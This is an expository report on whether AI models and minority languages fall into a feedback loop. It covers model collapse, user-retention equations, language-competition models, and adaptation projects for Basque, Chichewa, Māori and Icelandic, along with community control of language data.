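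The main objection to predictions of collapse is that the dramatic results come from experiments in which each generation's output replaces the previous training data, whereas in reality new text is added to the old. Suppose a language has 100 million words written by people, and each round adds 100 million written by machines. After ten rounds, the human text will be only about 9% of the corpus, but all of it will still be there, including the rare forms. If the machine text replaced the human text instead, the rare forms would survive only if the model had reproduced them. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of bias in models trained on synthetic text, cites work suggesting that collapse depends on how the data were generated and how much human data remains in the training data.

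This reply is strong for English and somewhat weaker for small languages. A Faroese corpus won't lose its human sentences either, but as the machine share grows, a developer with a fixed amount of training time will train the model on fewer of them. Rare forms then stay in the corpus but make up less of the model's training. A developer can avoid this by giving more weight to text known to be human, such as old newspapers and books, provided someone has kept it separate.

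Models can also stabilise after a number of generations, as they did in work by Kazdan and colleagues that Jarvis and colleagues cite. Jarvis and colleagues add that the extreme cases of collapse tend to come from rather small datasets, which they give as a reason to doubt that the problem is serious in general. But a small dataset is normal for a language with 95 million words online. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues assume plenty of data when they say people could train trillions of models before noticing any collapse.

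Finally, people usually tell a model which language they want, or write in it. A model generating text at random would produce mostly English, and the next model's training data would contain even less Albanian. But a user who asks for Albanian gets Albanian, so the language doesn't drop out of the generated text merely because it is rare. Jarvis and colleagues concede this, although they worry that steering a model through instructions can introduce its own biases.

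The concession rules out the most alarming possibility, that whole languages disappear from what models write. Variety within a language could still shrink, since people who ask for a text in Albanian seldom specify which rare verb forms it should contain. In Vanmassenhove's experiment, *présidentes* disappeared even though the systems were always translating into French.

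## When would the loop run away, and when would it settle?

In the simplest mathematical versions of the loop, a language loses more writers than it would if AI quality never changed, but the losses eventually stop. The loop runs away only if something else happens too, for example if speakers all leave at once when a model falls below some standard, or if their standard keeps rising. Nobody seems to have measured how speakers of a minority language react to a model's errors, so researchers can use the mathematics to find what the outcome depends on, but not to predict it for Basque or Faroese.

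*FairSense* (2025), a framework for simulating the long-term effects of software that learns from data, distinguishes balancing loops, which resist change, from reinforcing loops, which push a system further in the direction it is already moving. The language loop is reinforcing, but it can still settle. If a loss of 10 writers leads to a loss of 5 more, then 2.5 more and so on, the total loss approaches 20. If each round instead loses as many writers as the one before, the total grows without limit.

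### The retention equation

The loop that Sheng and colleagues describe goes back to Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They had in mind services such as speech recognition, which a company retrains on data from its own users. For each group of users, they assume that

users next round = users this round × retention rate + newcomers

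The share of a group's users who stay, called the retention rate, falls as the group's error rises. The number of newcomers is the same every round. After each round, the company retrains the service to minimise the average error over everyone still using it. A small group adds little to that average, so the retrained service mostly suits the large group.

A fixed point is a number of users at which arrivals equal departures. With 100 newcomers a round and a retention rate of 0.75, it is 400, because a quarter of the 400 users, or 100, leave each round. The fixed point is stable if the number of users returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows.

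Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a program that sorts points into two classes by drawing a straight line between them. One line works well for both groups of users, but the line that suits one group best gets only half of the other group's points right. Each group started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 a round, and its retention rate equalled the program's accuracy for that group. By chance, one group had slightly more users. Retraining moved the line in that group's favour, which drove away more of the other group. After 500 rounds, the data contained almost nothing from the other group.

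That group has lost its share of the data, but it still has users. It gets 1,000 newcomers a round and keeps about half of its users, so by the equation it settles at around 2,000 users. If the program made errors on only 1% of the favoured group's points, that group would grow to 100,000.

### Why an even balance can be unstable

In a simpler example, a service must choose a single number for everyone. Half of the users want 1 and half want −1, and a user's error is the squared distance from the number they want. Choosing 0 minimises average error and gives everyone an error of 1. Hashimoto and colleagues set the retention rate at e^(−error), so about 37% of each group stays.

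Now suppose the group that wants 1 has 1% more users than before and the other group has 1% fewer. The best choice moves to 0.01. The larger group's error falls to 0.98 and the smaller group's rises to 1.02, so slightly more of the larger group stays. Once the newcomers have arrived, the larger group is 1.1% above its starting size, and its lead keeps growing.

For groups of equal size, Hashimoto and colleagues show that the balance is unstable if

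S > k × (1 − ν) / (−ν′)

S measures how strongly the groups' errors respond to a small change in their shares, k is the number of groups, ν is the retention rate at the balance, and ν′ is the slope of the retention rate as error rises. In this example, S is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4, so the balance is unstable.

At a fixed point, 1 − ν is the share of users who have just arrived. Each group gains the same number of newcomers whatever the service does, which pulls the groups back towards balance. If the retention rate were e^(−2 × error), only 14% of users would stay each round, the right-hand side would rise to 6.4, and the balance would be stable. But if each user's error were the plain distance instead of its square, the best choice would jump to the larger group's number as soon as one group was larger. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no retention curve could then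 make the balance stable.

In both examples, more data would not help, because the groups need different things from a service that can offer only one. Languages also compete to some extent for a model's limited capacity, but small languages suffer mainly from a shortage of text. Whether the cause is conflicting needs or too little text, a group gets worse service as it shrinks.

### Training for the worst-served group

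Hashimoto and colleagues propose limiting the error of the worst-served group above a minimum size, such as 20% of users, instead of minimising the average error. The company doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. Training ignores every example with an error below a cut-off and gives the others more weight the further they exceed it. In the simulation with the straight line, this kept accuracy at about 80%. With ordinary training, the smaller group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds in most runs.

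They also tested the method on people, with an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and standard American English. They trained ten simple systems, which predict each word from the one before it, on different mixtures of the two dialects. Half used ordinary training and half used the remedy. Online workers completed 1,000 tasks. In each, they retyped ten tweets with one of the systems, rated their satisfaction and said whether they would use it again. Running a real service for many rounds would have cost too much, so the researchers put the answers into the retention equation.

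For African-American English, the remedy raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while both fell slightly for standard American English. If the rates stayed constant, a group that keeps 85% of its users would end up twice as large as one that keeps 70%.

However, the workers typed whichever dialect the researchers assigned, whether or not they spoke it, and people who say they would use a system again may not do so. The researchers also simulated the rounds, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the remedy than for the loop.

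Hashimoto and colleagues also concede that examples with high error may be bad data instead of text from a neglected group. This weakness in the remedy matters for small languages because many small corpora contain a lot of text in the wrong language, and a method that gives extra weight to whatever the model predicts badly might emphasise that text.

### How far does the smaller group shrink?

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, studied the same equation. They proved that if a group always gets better service as its share grows, a share that starts to fall will keep falling. But in their main case it falls towards a limit:

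size of A / size of B → (newcomers to A / newcomers to B) × (1 − retention of B) / (1 − retention of A)

If A and B attract equal numbers of newcomers, but A keeps 90% of its users while B keeps 60%, A ends up four times as large as B. B's share disappears only if A loses almost nobody or B attracts no newcomers.

Zhang and colleagues also found that giving both groups the same error rate keeps each group's share in line with its share of newcomers. Other common fairness rules, such as approving loans for the same proportion of each group, can let the shares drift apart because they don't equalise whatever makes people leave. By the same reasoning, a developer could close the gap between Igbo and English on exam questions and still lose Igbo speakers if clumsy writing puts them off.

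*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) leaves out newcomers and reaches a harsher result. It assumes that a group grows if it gets more accurate predictions than the others and shrinks if it gets less accurate ones. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that if a company always retrains to the most accurate model possible, only one group survives in any stable outcome. Real training falls short of this ideal, for example because data are limited or the model memorises mistakes in them, and they show that such flaws can let groups coexist.

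As a correction, they also propose training as if a group below its target share were above it by the same amount. If the target is 50% and the group has fallen to 40%, the company trains as if the group made up 60%. In their theory, this turns an unstable balance into a stable one.

Saig and Rosenfeld list assumptions that may not hold, and at least three of them fail for languages. They assume that a company trains only on current data, but a corpus also contains old text. They assume that no outside force can rescue a group, but governments and schools support many minority languages. They also assume that each person belongs to one group, but most speakers of a minority language could count as users of either that language or the majority one.

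### An invented example that settles

The following numbers are made up for easy arithmetic and don't describe a real language. Suppose that a model's error in a language is 5/√n, where n is the number of people who write in it. With 400 writers the error is 0.25, and with 100 it is 0.5. The retention rate is 1 minus the error, and 100 new writers join each round. The number of writers settles when

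n × 5/√n = 100

The left-hand side, the number who leave, simplifies to 5√n, so √n is 20 and n is 400.

Now suppose the number of new writers falls by half, to 50 a round, perhaps because fewer schools teach the language. Then 5√n = 50, and n settles at 100. If the error had stayed at 0.25, n would have settled at 200. The loop therefore increases the loss from half of the writers to three-quarters, but the number of writers still settles.

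| Rounds after the fall in newcomers | Writers if the error stays at 0.25 | Writers if the error depends on their number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 350 | 350 |
| 2 | 313 | 306 |
| 5 | 247 | 210 |
| 10 | 211 | 132 |
| In the end | 200 | 100 |

The two columns are the same after one round and nearly the same after two, so a researcher who compared only two or three successive models would probably miss the feedback.

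How strongly the loop amplifies a decline depends on how steeply error falls as text increases. If the error is proportional to 1/n^β, the number of people who leave each round is proportional to n^(1−β). As long as β is below 1, fewer people leave as the community shrinks, so departures eventually match arrivals. If β were above 1, departures would rise as the community shrank, and the loop could run away. Longpre and colleagues estimate β for six languages at between 0.26 and 0.64. Halving the number of newcomers would then shrink the community to 39% of its original size at the lowest β and 15% at the highest. But β describes how a model's error in predicting text falls with more data, and speakers may not leave in proportion to that error.

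### A tipping point

The outcome changes if people tolerate a model until it falls below some standard and then give up on it. Suppose the retention rate is 0.9 when the error is below 0.3 and 0.2 otherwise, with 50 newcomers a round. The number of writers can then settle at either 500 or an average of 62.5. With 500 writers the error is 0.22, so a tenth of them leave each round. With 62.5 the error is 0.63, so four-fifths leave. In both cases 50 writers leave each round, matching the number of newcomers.

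The error reaches 0.3 at about 278 writers, which is the tipping point. A language that stays above it after a disturbance returns to 500 writers, but one pushed below it falls to 62.5, even if the disturbance lasted only one round.

Recovering from a collapse takes more newcomers than preventing one. If the number of newcomers shrank gradually, the language would stay at the upper resting point until fewer than 28 arrived each round. After a collapse, it would recover only if more than 222 arrived each round, so a return to 50 would not be enough. A one-time campaign would also work if it brought in at least 216 extra writers. With 200, the number of writers would drop back to 62.5. A developer could also remove the lower resting point without any new writers by cutting the error at every level of text by 53%, for example through better transfer from other languages.

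Whether real speakers behave like this is unknown. The pattern in Daepp and Slaughter's chatbot logs would fit a threshold, but their study compared different languages and didn't follow anyone who gave up.

### Where languages differ from the equation

Text accumulates, but the equation assumes that a company trains only on what its current users provide. Suppose instead that each writer produces one unit of text a round and the error depends on all the text so far. Even if the language started with no text, 62.5 writers would produce more than 278 units in five rounds. The error would fall below 0.3 and most writers would then stay, so the lower resting point would be temporary.

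Parliamentary clerks, Bible translators and others who would write anyway also add text. If together they produced as much each round as 216 of the example's writers, the error would never stay above 0.3, so the language could not get stuck at the lower point. Chang similarly treats the feedback as depending on what the new text consists of, how much models influence it, and what opportunities people have to write independently.

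The third difference works against small languages. Their speakers compare a model's Faroese or Papiamentu with its English, which keeps improving. If the highest error that speakers accept falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the language in the example needs 625 writers to stay above the tipping point. It has 500, so they start to leave, even though the model works as well in their language as before.

Accumulated text may not keep up with speakers' rising standards. If the error that speakers accept falls by a tenth each round, the amount of text needed grows by 23% a round, while a steady number of writers adds only the same amount each time. More encouragingly, the gap between models' exam scores in minority languages and in English is shrinking. If their writing followed the same pattern, the models would be improving faster than the standard rises.

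The equation also assumes only one service, whereas *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) analyses several competing ones. In its stable outcomes, each group of users ends up with a single service, and users are better off overall than they would be with only one provider. A small language could be safe if one developer specialised in it.

Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, add that people also choose services out of habit. They prove that if habit decides at least half of the choices, a service can end up arbitrarily bad for the whole population even though a good model exists, because it learns only from the people who already use it. For example, a developer with no Papiamentu-speaking users never sees its model's mistakes in Papiamentu, and Papiamentu speakers have no reason to start using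 its service. They propose learning from the answers of other developers' models, which works if those models are good. In a small language, this would mean training on more machine-made text.

### Models of language competition

Researchers were using similar mathematics to study language shift long before chatbots. In the best-known model, by Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, two languages compete for speakers, and people are more likely to adopt a language that has more speakers and higher status. If x is the share of the population that speaks one of the languages, it changes at the rate

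dx/dt = (1 − x) × c × s × x^a − x × c × (1 − s) × (1 − x)^a

The first term is the rate at which people adopt the language, and the second is the rate at which they abandon it. The status s runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two languages have equal status. The constant c sets the speed of change, and a sets how strongly the number of speakers affects how many more people adopt the language.

Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to the decline of languages such as Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Quechua in 42 regions, and found that a was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25. When a is above 1, halving the number of speakers of a small language more than halves the number of people who adopt it, while its remaining speakers leave at about the same rate. One of the two languages therefore always dies out. *Diversity, competition, extinction* (2010) confirms this by calculating that small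 disturbances die away when everyone speaks the same language, whichever it is.

The equation also has a tipping point, where the two terms are equal:

x / (1 − x) = ((1 − s) / s)^(1/(a − 1))

If a is 1.31, a language with a status of 0.4 survives only if more than 79% of people speak it, and a language spoken by 20% of people needs a status above 0.61 to survive. These figures are very uncertain. The 79% threshold ranges from 67% to more than 99% within one standard deviation of a.

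Abrams and Strogatz acknowledge that bilingual societies exist, but argue that the two language communities in them mostly lived apart until recently. They cite Quebec French as evidence that policy, education and advertising can slow a decline by raising a language's status. When they extended their equation so that status responds to the state of the language, a bilingual society became stable.

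The main objection to the original equation is that it leaves out bilingual people. *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* adds them and finds that two languages can coexist if they are similar enough, as Galician and Spanish may be. Seoane and Mira's 2017 review, *Modeling the life and death of competing languages*, reports that later data on Galician also fit stable coexistence.

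The effect of bilingual people depends on a model's assumptions. In some models, they speed up the loss of a language when everyone is closely connected. According to Seoane and Mira, bilingual people protect the smaller language in one group of models only if speakers of each language see them as representing the other language and people rarely stop being bilingual. Seoane and Mira also warn that surveys differ on who counts as bilingual.

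*Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (Louf, Sánchez and Ramasco, 2021) checked the theory against tweets from 16 countries and regions. In Belgium, Dutch and French speakers mostly live on either side of a clear border, while in Catalonia speakers of Catalan and Spanish are mixed together. Both patterns have lasted for generations, but earlier models can't explain them. In the paper's own model, languages coexist when the other language is easy to learn and bilingual people prefer to use the endangered one. A chatbot that works poorly in the endangered language could weaken that preference.

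Distance can also protect a language. Brown and Wrathmall (2023), in *Geographical modelling of language decline*, simulated the retreat of Cornish using a map of where people live in Cornwall today. The border between the languages stayed where it was when there was no bias towards English, but with enough bias Cornish died out, as it actually did by about 1800. A chatbot is equally close to people on both sides of a language border, so distance would offer less protection against it.

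A good fit to historical data doesn't prove that a model has the right causes. *Language extinction and linguistic fronts* uses a different equation that fits the same declines at least as well as Abrams and Strogatz's. *Principles of parametric estimation in modeling* raises the broader problem of giving clear meanings to the parameters in such models, which include status. Estimates of the same language's status can differ a lot. *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* puts Galician's at 0.26, while Seoane and Mira report 0.46 from later data and a different version of the model.

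Most of these models track the number of speakers, but step 2 of the loop concerns which language bilingual people choose. Uriarte and Sperlich (2021), in *A behavioural model of minority language shift*, study that choice in the Basque Country, Ireland and Wales, where schools keep producing new bilinguals but use of the minority language is declining. In their model, bilingual people choose a language for each interaction. The model could naturally be extended to chatbots, since a Basque speaker who opens one makes the same kind of choice.

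## What has been done to weaken the loop, and did it work?

Researchers have had the clearest success with step 1. Several teams have taught an existing model a small language and raised its test scores by about ten points or more, using a tiny fraction of the text available in English. Iceland has found a way around step 4 by giving its text directly to OpenAI. Steps 2 and 3 are harder to judge because the best-documented projects measured how good their models became, not whether people then used or wrote the language more.

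### Teaching an existing model a small language

A small language has too little text to train a good model from scratch, so teams usually take an open-weight multilingual model and continue its pretraining on text in that language. *BYOL*, which a Microsoft lab published in January 2026, gives rough limits for when this makes sense. In the table, Inuktitut, Chichewa and Māori are the lab's own test cases, and the other examples are based on how much text each language has.

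| Words in FineWeb2 | Recommended method | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 million | Translate into English and back | Inuktitut |
| 5 million to 2 billion | Continued pretraining | Chichewa, Māori, Faroese, Welsh, Icelandic |
| 2 billion to 100 billion | Light training for particular tasks | Hindi, Slovak |
| Over 100 billion | Little or none | Russian |

Fewer than 4% of people in Malawi, where Chichewa is widely spoken, speak English, so most can't switch to it when a model handles Chichewa poorly. Nearly all Māori speakers know English and can switch, so the loop applies more closely to Māori.

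The Microsoft team trained Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model, on equal parts of web text in the new language, educational text in English, and similar English text machine-translated into that language. The Chichewa mixture came to 433 million tokens, only about 145 million of them from Chichewa web pages, and the Māori mixture came to 745 million. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) used much more text, training Meta's Llama 3.1 on 4.3 million Basque documents, or about 3.5 billion tokens. Both teams also trained their models on requests and answers so that people could use them as chatbots.

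| Language | Starting model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chichewa | Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 36.9 | 50.9 |
| Chichewa | Gemma 3, 12 billion | 44.5 | 55.5 |
| Māori | Gemma 3, 4 billion | 37.0 | 48.4 |
| Basque | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 50.8 | 62.3 |
| Basque | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 68.1 | 77.5 |

The Basque tests differ from the others, so the rows can be compared only within a language. In Chichewa, the adapted model with 4 billion parameters scored slightly higher than an ordinary Gemma 3 with 27 billion, which scored 49.9, so training on a modest amount of text helped about as much as making the model seven times larger.

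The adapted models still trail the best commercial ones. On a short version of Global MMLU that professionals translated into Chichewa, the larger model rose from 55% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 86% in Chichewa on the full test in May 2026. Small open models are mostly useful to people who need a cheap model they can run on their own computers.

Sainz and colleagues also asked speakers to judge the writing, which most multilingual tests don't do. Over two weeks, 1,680 Basque speakers wrote prompts and compared pairs of answers, giving 12,890 verdicts that rated content and language separately. On language, the 70-billion-parameter model tied with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024. On content it ranked below both, though its knowledge of local Basque matters was better than GPT-4o's. The judges were mostly graduates with strong Basque, and the researchers had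 to ban some people who clicked through quickly to try to win the prizes. Even so, this is good evidence that a few billion tokens are enough for a model to write Basque about as well as much larger commercial models did at the time.

The adapted Basque model also did best on Western Basque, a dialect, in *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026).

### What the adaptation costs

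Continued pretraining makes a model forget some of what it knew. In the Basque experiments, the gains came at the expense of English and Spanish. The Microsoft team largely avoided this by averaging the parameters of two models:

merged model = 0.4 × general Gemma + 0.6 × Chichewa Gemma

Merging works because both models started from the same parameters. The merged model kept nearly all the improvement in Chichewa and recovered most of what the Chichewa model had lost in other languages and in safety training. On an English test for toxic language, the 4-billion-parameter general model scored 81, the Chichewa model 42 and the merged model 78.

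English tests are a weak check on safety in Chichewa, though. The Tech Policy Press article *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing* describes UbuntuGuard, a safety test based on questions by 155 specialists in six African countries. Results from UbuntuGuard showed that tests centred on English overestimate how safe models are in other languages.

The computing can be very cheap. Training the Chichewa model took four passes through its text mixture, about 1.7 billion tokens in total. By the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token, a single Nvidia H100 chip could do this for the 4-billion-parameter model in about two days. Preparing the text must have cost much more.

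Keeping a national model competitive is expensive. The Basque project has been allocated 129,621 node hours on a Spanish supercomputer for six months from February 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque*. Each node has four H100 chips, so the allocation would be worth about a million dollars at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

Such models also become outdated quickly. In May 2026 the blogger xezpeleta noted in *Zein hizkuntza eredu da hobea euskaraz* that general open models such as Qwen and Gemma were improving noticeably in Basque, and asked whether they had caught up with the specialised ones. The Basque team had recently released models based on Qwen. The collected text can be reused each time a better starting model appears, so it will probably stay useful for longer than the models.

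### Translating in and out of English

For languages with almost no text, *BYOL* recommends putting a translator between the speaker and the model. The paper describes one for Inuktitut, trained on the proceedings of Nunavut's legislature, news articles, children's books and machine-made sentence pairs.

On BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one, the system scored 32.8 into English, compared with 29.2 for Microsoft's commercial translator. Into Inuktitut, it scored 16.3, compared with Microsoft's 11.9. GPT-5, without special training, scored less than 6 into Inuktitut even when given five examples.

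The team then gave three OpenAI models exam questions in Inuktitut. The models were far less accurate than in English, but their accuracy rose by 11.5% to 14.6% when the questions were first translated into English. Because the answers were multiple-choice, the test didn't require translation into Inuktitut, which is the harder direction for the translator. In a real conversation, the speaker would also have to read the translator's Inuktitut.

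This method could weaken step 2, because people could write to a chatbot in Inuktitut and get answers in the same language. It does less for step 4, because every answer is machine-translated, and if people publish the answers, the next corpus will fill with text that reads like a translation.

### Synthetic text made on purpose

Machine-made text can also help a model when developers choose and clean it. *BYOL* tested this by training the same 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on four mixtures of training text. The scores are for the model before chatbot training, so they differ slightly from those above.

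| Training text | Average score in Chichewa |
|---|---|
| None | 39.95 |
| Chichewa web text as collected | 48.77 |
| The same text, rewritten by a language model | 49.44 |
| Rewritten text plus English | 49.60 |
| Rewritten text, English and translated English | 51.82 |

Ordinary, noisy Chichewa web text accounts for about three-quarters of the gain, and translated text for about a fifth. This supports step 1, since text that people had written in the language mattered most. It also shows that adding synthetic text can help further.

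The tests may overstate the benefit of the translated text. Ten of them were machine-translated, so a model trained on translated text could score higher on them without writing better Chichewa. A language model also did the rewriting, and it might have dropped rare forms, as happens in uncontrolled machine text. The team used GPT-5 to judge the quality of answers. Having Chichewa speakers compare answers, as in the Basque study, would test both concerns better.

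Sainz and colleagues had Llama 3.1 write a million requests and answers in English, and mixed them with ordinary Basque text so that a model could learn Basque without losing its ability to work as a chatbot. The best large model needed no requests or answers in Basque, but scores were up to 12 points lower without the Basque text. A language with a decent corpus can therefore have a chatbot before anyone pays speakers to write thousands of example answers.

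Results conflict on whether adding ordinary English text to the minority-language training text helps. It made almost no difference for Gemma in Chichewa. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025), an older Llama 2 model scored 27.4% on Basque tests before further training, 28.8% after training on Basque alone and 34.1% after training on Basque and English. Guessing would score 25.6%, so Llama 2 started with almost no ability in Basque. Gemma already had some ability in Chichewa, which may explain the different results.

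A closely related language can be a better source of training text than machine translation. In AlgorithmWatch's *ChatGPT-like models boom, but small languages remain in shadows*, a researcher on a Galician project says that half of its training data was Portuguese text the team had adapted. This isn't an option for Basque, which has no known relatives.

### One language, one region or a hundred languages

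*Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), distinguishes three kinds of model that developers build to serve smaller languages.

| | Typical builders | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massively multilingual (100 or more languages) | Large US companies | Draws on knowledge from many languages | Expensive, and the languages compete for room |
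| Regional (10 to 20 languages) | Universities, governments and non-profits in poorer regions | Fits local languages and cultures better | Less text in total to learn from |
| Single-language | Public bodies and companies | All its capacity goes to one language | Too little text in the smallest languages |

SEA-LION, a regional model from Singapore's national AI programme, covers 13 languages, including English, Chinese, Javanese, Burmese and Khmer, according to Slator's *Three Things to Help Improve Low-Resource Language AI, According to Stanford*. Nigeria's government promised in 2024 to back the company Awarri in building a model for local languages, according to The Star's *When AI fails the language test* (2024).

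*Mind the (Language) Gap* doesn't name one kind of model as best. As Slator summarises it, massively multilingual models sometimes beat single-language ones where text is very scarce, because the single-language model has too little to train on. *Goldfish* (2024) helps explain why results are mixed. It trained small separate models for 350 languages, which did better than large multilingual models on a grammar test but no better than guessing on reasoning. The large models of the time were bad at predicting text in small languages. One with 7.1 billion parameters did worse in 43% of its languages than a simple program that looks only at the previous token.

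This fits Jeha and colleagues' finding that a model can get knowledge from English but needs text in a language to write it well. The Chichewa, Māori and Basque projects get some of the knowledge and some of the writing ability by specialising a multilingual model in one language. In *La Leaderboard* (2025), which compares models on the languages of Spain and Latin America, such specialists scored highest in the language they targeted. Models trained on a large multilingual corpus from the start scored more evenly across languages, and training on requests and answers alone did little for reasoning. Continued pretraining therefore looks like the best use of a limited budget for a language the size of Basque, but a massively multilingual model plus a translator is probably the only realistic choice for one with a few million words of text.

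### Helping people use and write the language

Measures against steps 2 and 3 often start with things more basic than chatbots. In *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, Pava, Mullaney and colleagues list five things a written language needs first, including fonts, a keyboard and standard codes for its letters. Like Soria, they describe a cycle in which missing tools and missing data reinforce each other.

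The examples of Māori and Welsh suggest that a language can escape this loop. Both have good tools despite small corpora, thanks to community projects and public money. Mongolian has a fairly large corpus, but support for its script is incomplete. Good tools also don't guarantee everyday use. Latin is among the 33 languages with the best digital support, out of more than 7,800, though few people use it in daily life.

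Speech technology helps people who speak a language but seldom write it. Transcribing a minute of recording by hand can take an hour, but software could turn radio archives and interviews into text automatically. Some recent speech generators need only five minutes of recordings. According to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, the government collected thousands of hours of recordings by asking the public to donate them through a website, with the president as patron. It also reimbursed companies for half the cost of developing products that used Icelandic language technology.

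Paying people to write would act on step 3 most directly. If a public body paid 10 cents a word, five million words would cost $500,000 and would bring a language with no text to the point where the *BYOL* team considers continued pretraining possible. The same money would add about 5% to the Faroese text in FineWeb2 and 0.3% to the Icelandic, so paid writing would make the most difference in the languages with the least text. If speakers give up on a model whose quality is below some threshold, a single large payment might achieve more than the same sum spread over many years.

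None of this yet shows that better AI leads people to write more. In the Basque study, 1,680 people wrote to a chatbot in Basque when somebody organised it and offered prizes, and the researchers published the prompts and ratings for developers to use. The study didn't follow what those people wrote afterwards. The *BYOL* team tested its models on exams and translations. The better-documented increases in use came from people working without much help from AI, such as the volunteers who created the Nawat Wikipedia and the schools that taught Basque to a new generation.

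More published text would not necessarily mean a healthier language either. *LIMBA* (Carta, Chessa and colleagues, 2024) describes Sardinian as spreading in public and formal settings while Italian takes over everyday conversation, especially in the larger towns. The amount of Sardinian text could therefore grow while fewer families speak the language. The project described in the paper aims to build basic tools for generating Sardinian data, and was still under development at the time.

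### Getting text into the next corpus

Iceland dealt with step 4 by approaching developers. In May 2022 its president and a minister visited American technology companies to show them the text and software the state had paid for. The visit led to a collaboration between OpenAI and Miðeind, an Icelandic software company. Icelanders first helped train GPT-4 with examples of good answers. By September 2024, OpenAI had also received more than 4 billion words of Icelandic, over twice as many as FineWeb2 contains, and had used them in GPT-4 Turbo and every later model.

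Donated text can't get lost in crawling, language identification or quality filtering. It would still be available for the next model if Icelanders wrote less online next year.

The ministry says that the GPT models improved gradually with each update in Miðeind's tests. But the models also improved in languages whose governments had given OpenAI nothing, so the tests can't show how much the donation helped. The method also needs a willing developer. The Welsh government works with OpenAI too, but a researcher at the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, which works on Catalan, told AlgorithmWatch that Google, Meta and Amazon had shown no interest despite several requests.

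Much of the best writing in any language is in books under copyright. Under an agreement with the Writers' Union, authors contribute manuscripts to Iceland's programme. The programme cuts them into fragments of about 500 words, shuffles the fragments and by default removes the author's name. A model can then learn from the prose but can't easily reproduce a whole book or imitate a particular novelist. This also limits what it can learn about how a long story is structured.

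Archives are another source of training text. The National Library of Scotland now offers its digital collections in formats ready for machine learning, and India's Data Vatika has data in all 22 of the country's official languages, according to The GovLab's *Data Commons for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Pava and colleagues report that software that reads scanned pages at least halves the time needed to transcribe them. Old books and newspapers also have the advantage of containing no chatbot-written text. But some languages have little left to scan. Rodrigo Agerri, a Basque researcher, told AlgorithmWatch that text on the scale available for English or Spanish doesn't exist in Basque, online or offline.

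Communities with almost no data in their language need to know what to collect and how much. In July 2026 the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI) published a framework for a "minimum viable dataset", announced in *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*. According to CODI's *Towards an equitable cultural and linguistic representation and participation*, its working group set out to define several tiers of dataset, each tied to a practical use. A community that only wants its language to be searchable online would need less data than one that wants a chatbot. Each community would choose its own goal, check how well AI currently represents its language and plan what to collect next.

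Unlike *BYOL*'s tiers, which depend only on the number of words, the framework also covers whether the data represent a culture accurately and who controls them. Machine-translating English web pages would help a language reach *BYOL*'s second tier, but the coalition holds that "Translation is not representation." The coalition plans to turn the framework into a toolkit next, so it is too early to judge the framework by its results.

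### Who controls the text

Iceland let anyone, including companies, use everything its programme produced free of charge, aiming to get Icelandic into as many products as possible. Many Indigenous communities want to settle ownership before releasing data. Pava and colleagues give the example of the Māori Data Sovereignty Network and describe frameworks under which communities claim collective rights over how others collect, store, share and reuse their language data, including in AI. Some communities may decide not to digitise their language at all, and Pava and colleagues argue that the decision should be theirs.

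One reason is that many communities distrust technology companies after centuries of exploitation by outsiders, and the Bible translations that dominate small corpora remind some of them of missionaries. Another is that communities lose bargaining power once a company has trained a model on their openly licensed text. They can't take the text back, and they may have to pay for the service built on it. Iceland took a smaller risk than most because it has its own state and schools to protect Icelandic whatever OpenAI does, while Māori speakers are a minority in a mostly English-speaking country.

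The obvious objection to refusing access is that developers will use poorer text instead. *BYOL* took its Māori training text from public web crawls and machine translation, so closing the archives wouldn't prevent anyone from making a Māori model, but the model would learn from worse Māori. Machine-written pages spread on the Greenlandic Wikipedia, where hardly anyone was there to correct them.

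This reply is strong if poor models drive speakers to English, but the evidence for that is weak. If most people choose a language for other reasons, a community loses less by withholding its text. A community that wants control can also build its own tools while general chatbots remain mediocre in its language. Pava and colleagues credit community-led projects that need little data for much of the good digital support that Māori now has.

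Communities can compromise between giving text away and withholding it. *Mind the (Language) Gap* recommends ownership rules that give developers access while protecting the people who produced the data, and suggests that communities could co-own the results. Iceland's agreement with its writers is one working example. The Mozilla Data Collective, a marketplace for AI data that started in November 2025, seeks a similar compromise through community ownership and consent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026). Communities can set conditions this way for recordings and archives that they still hold, but not for text that crawlers have already copied.
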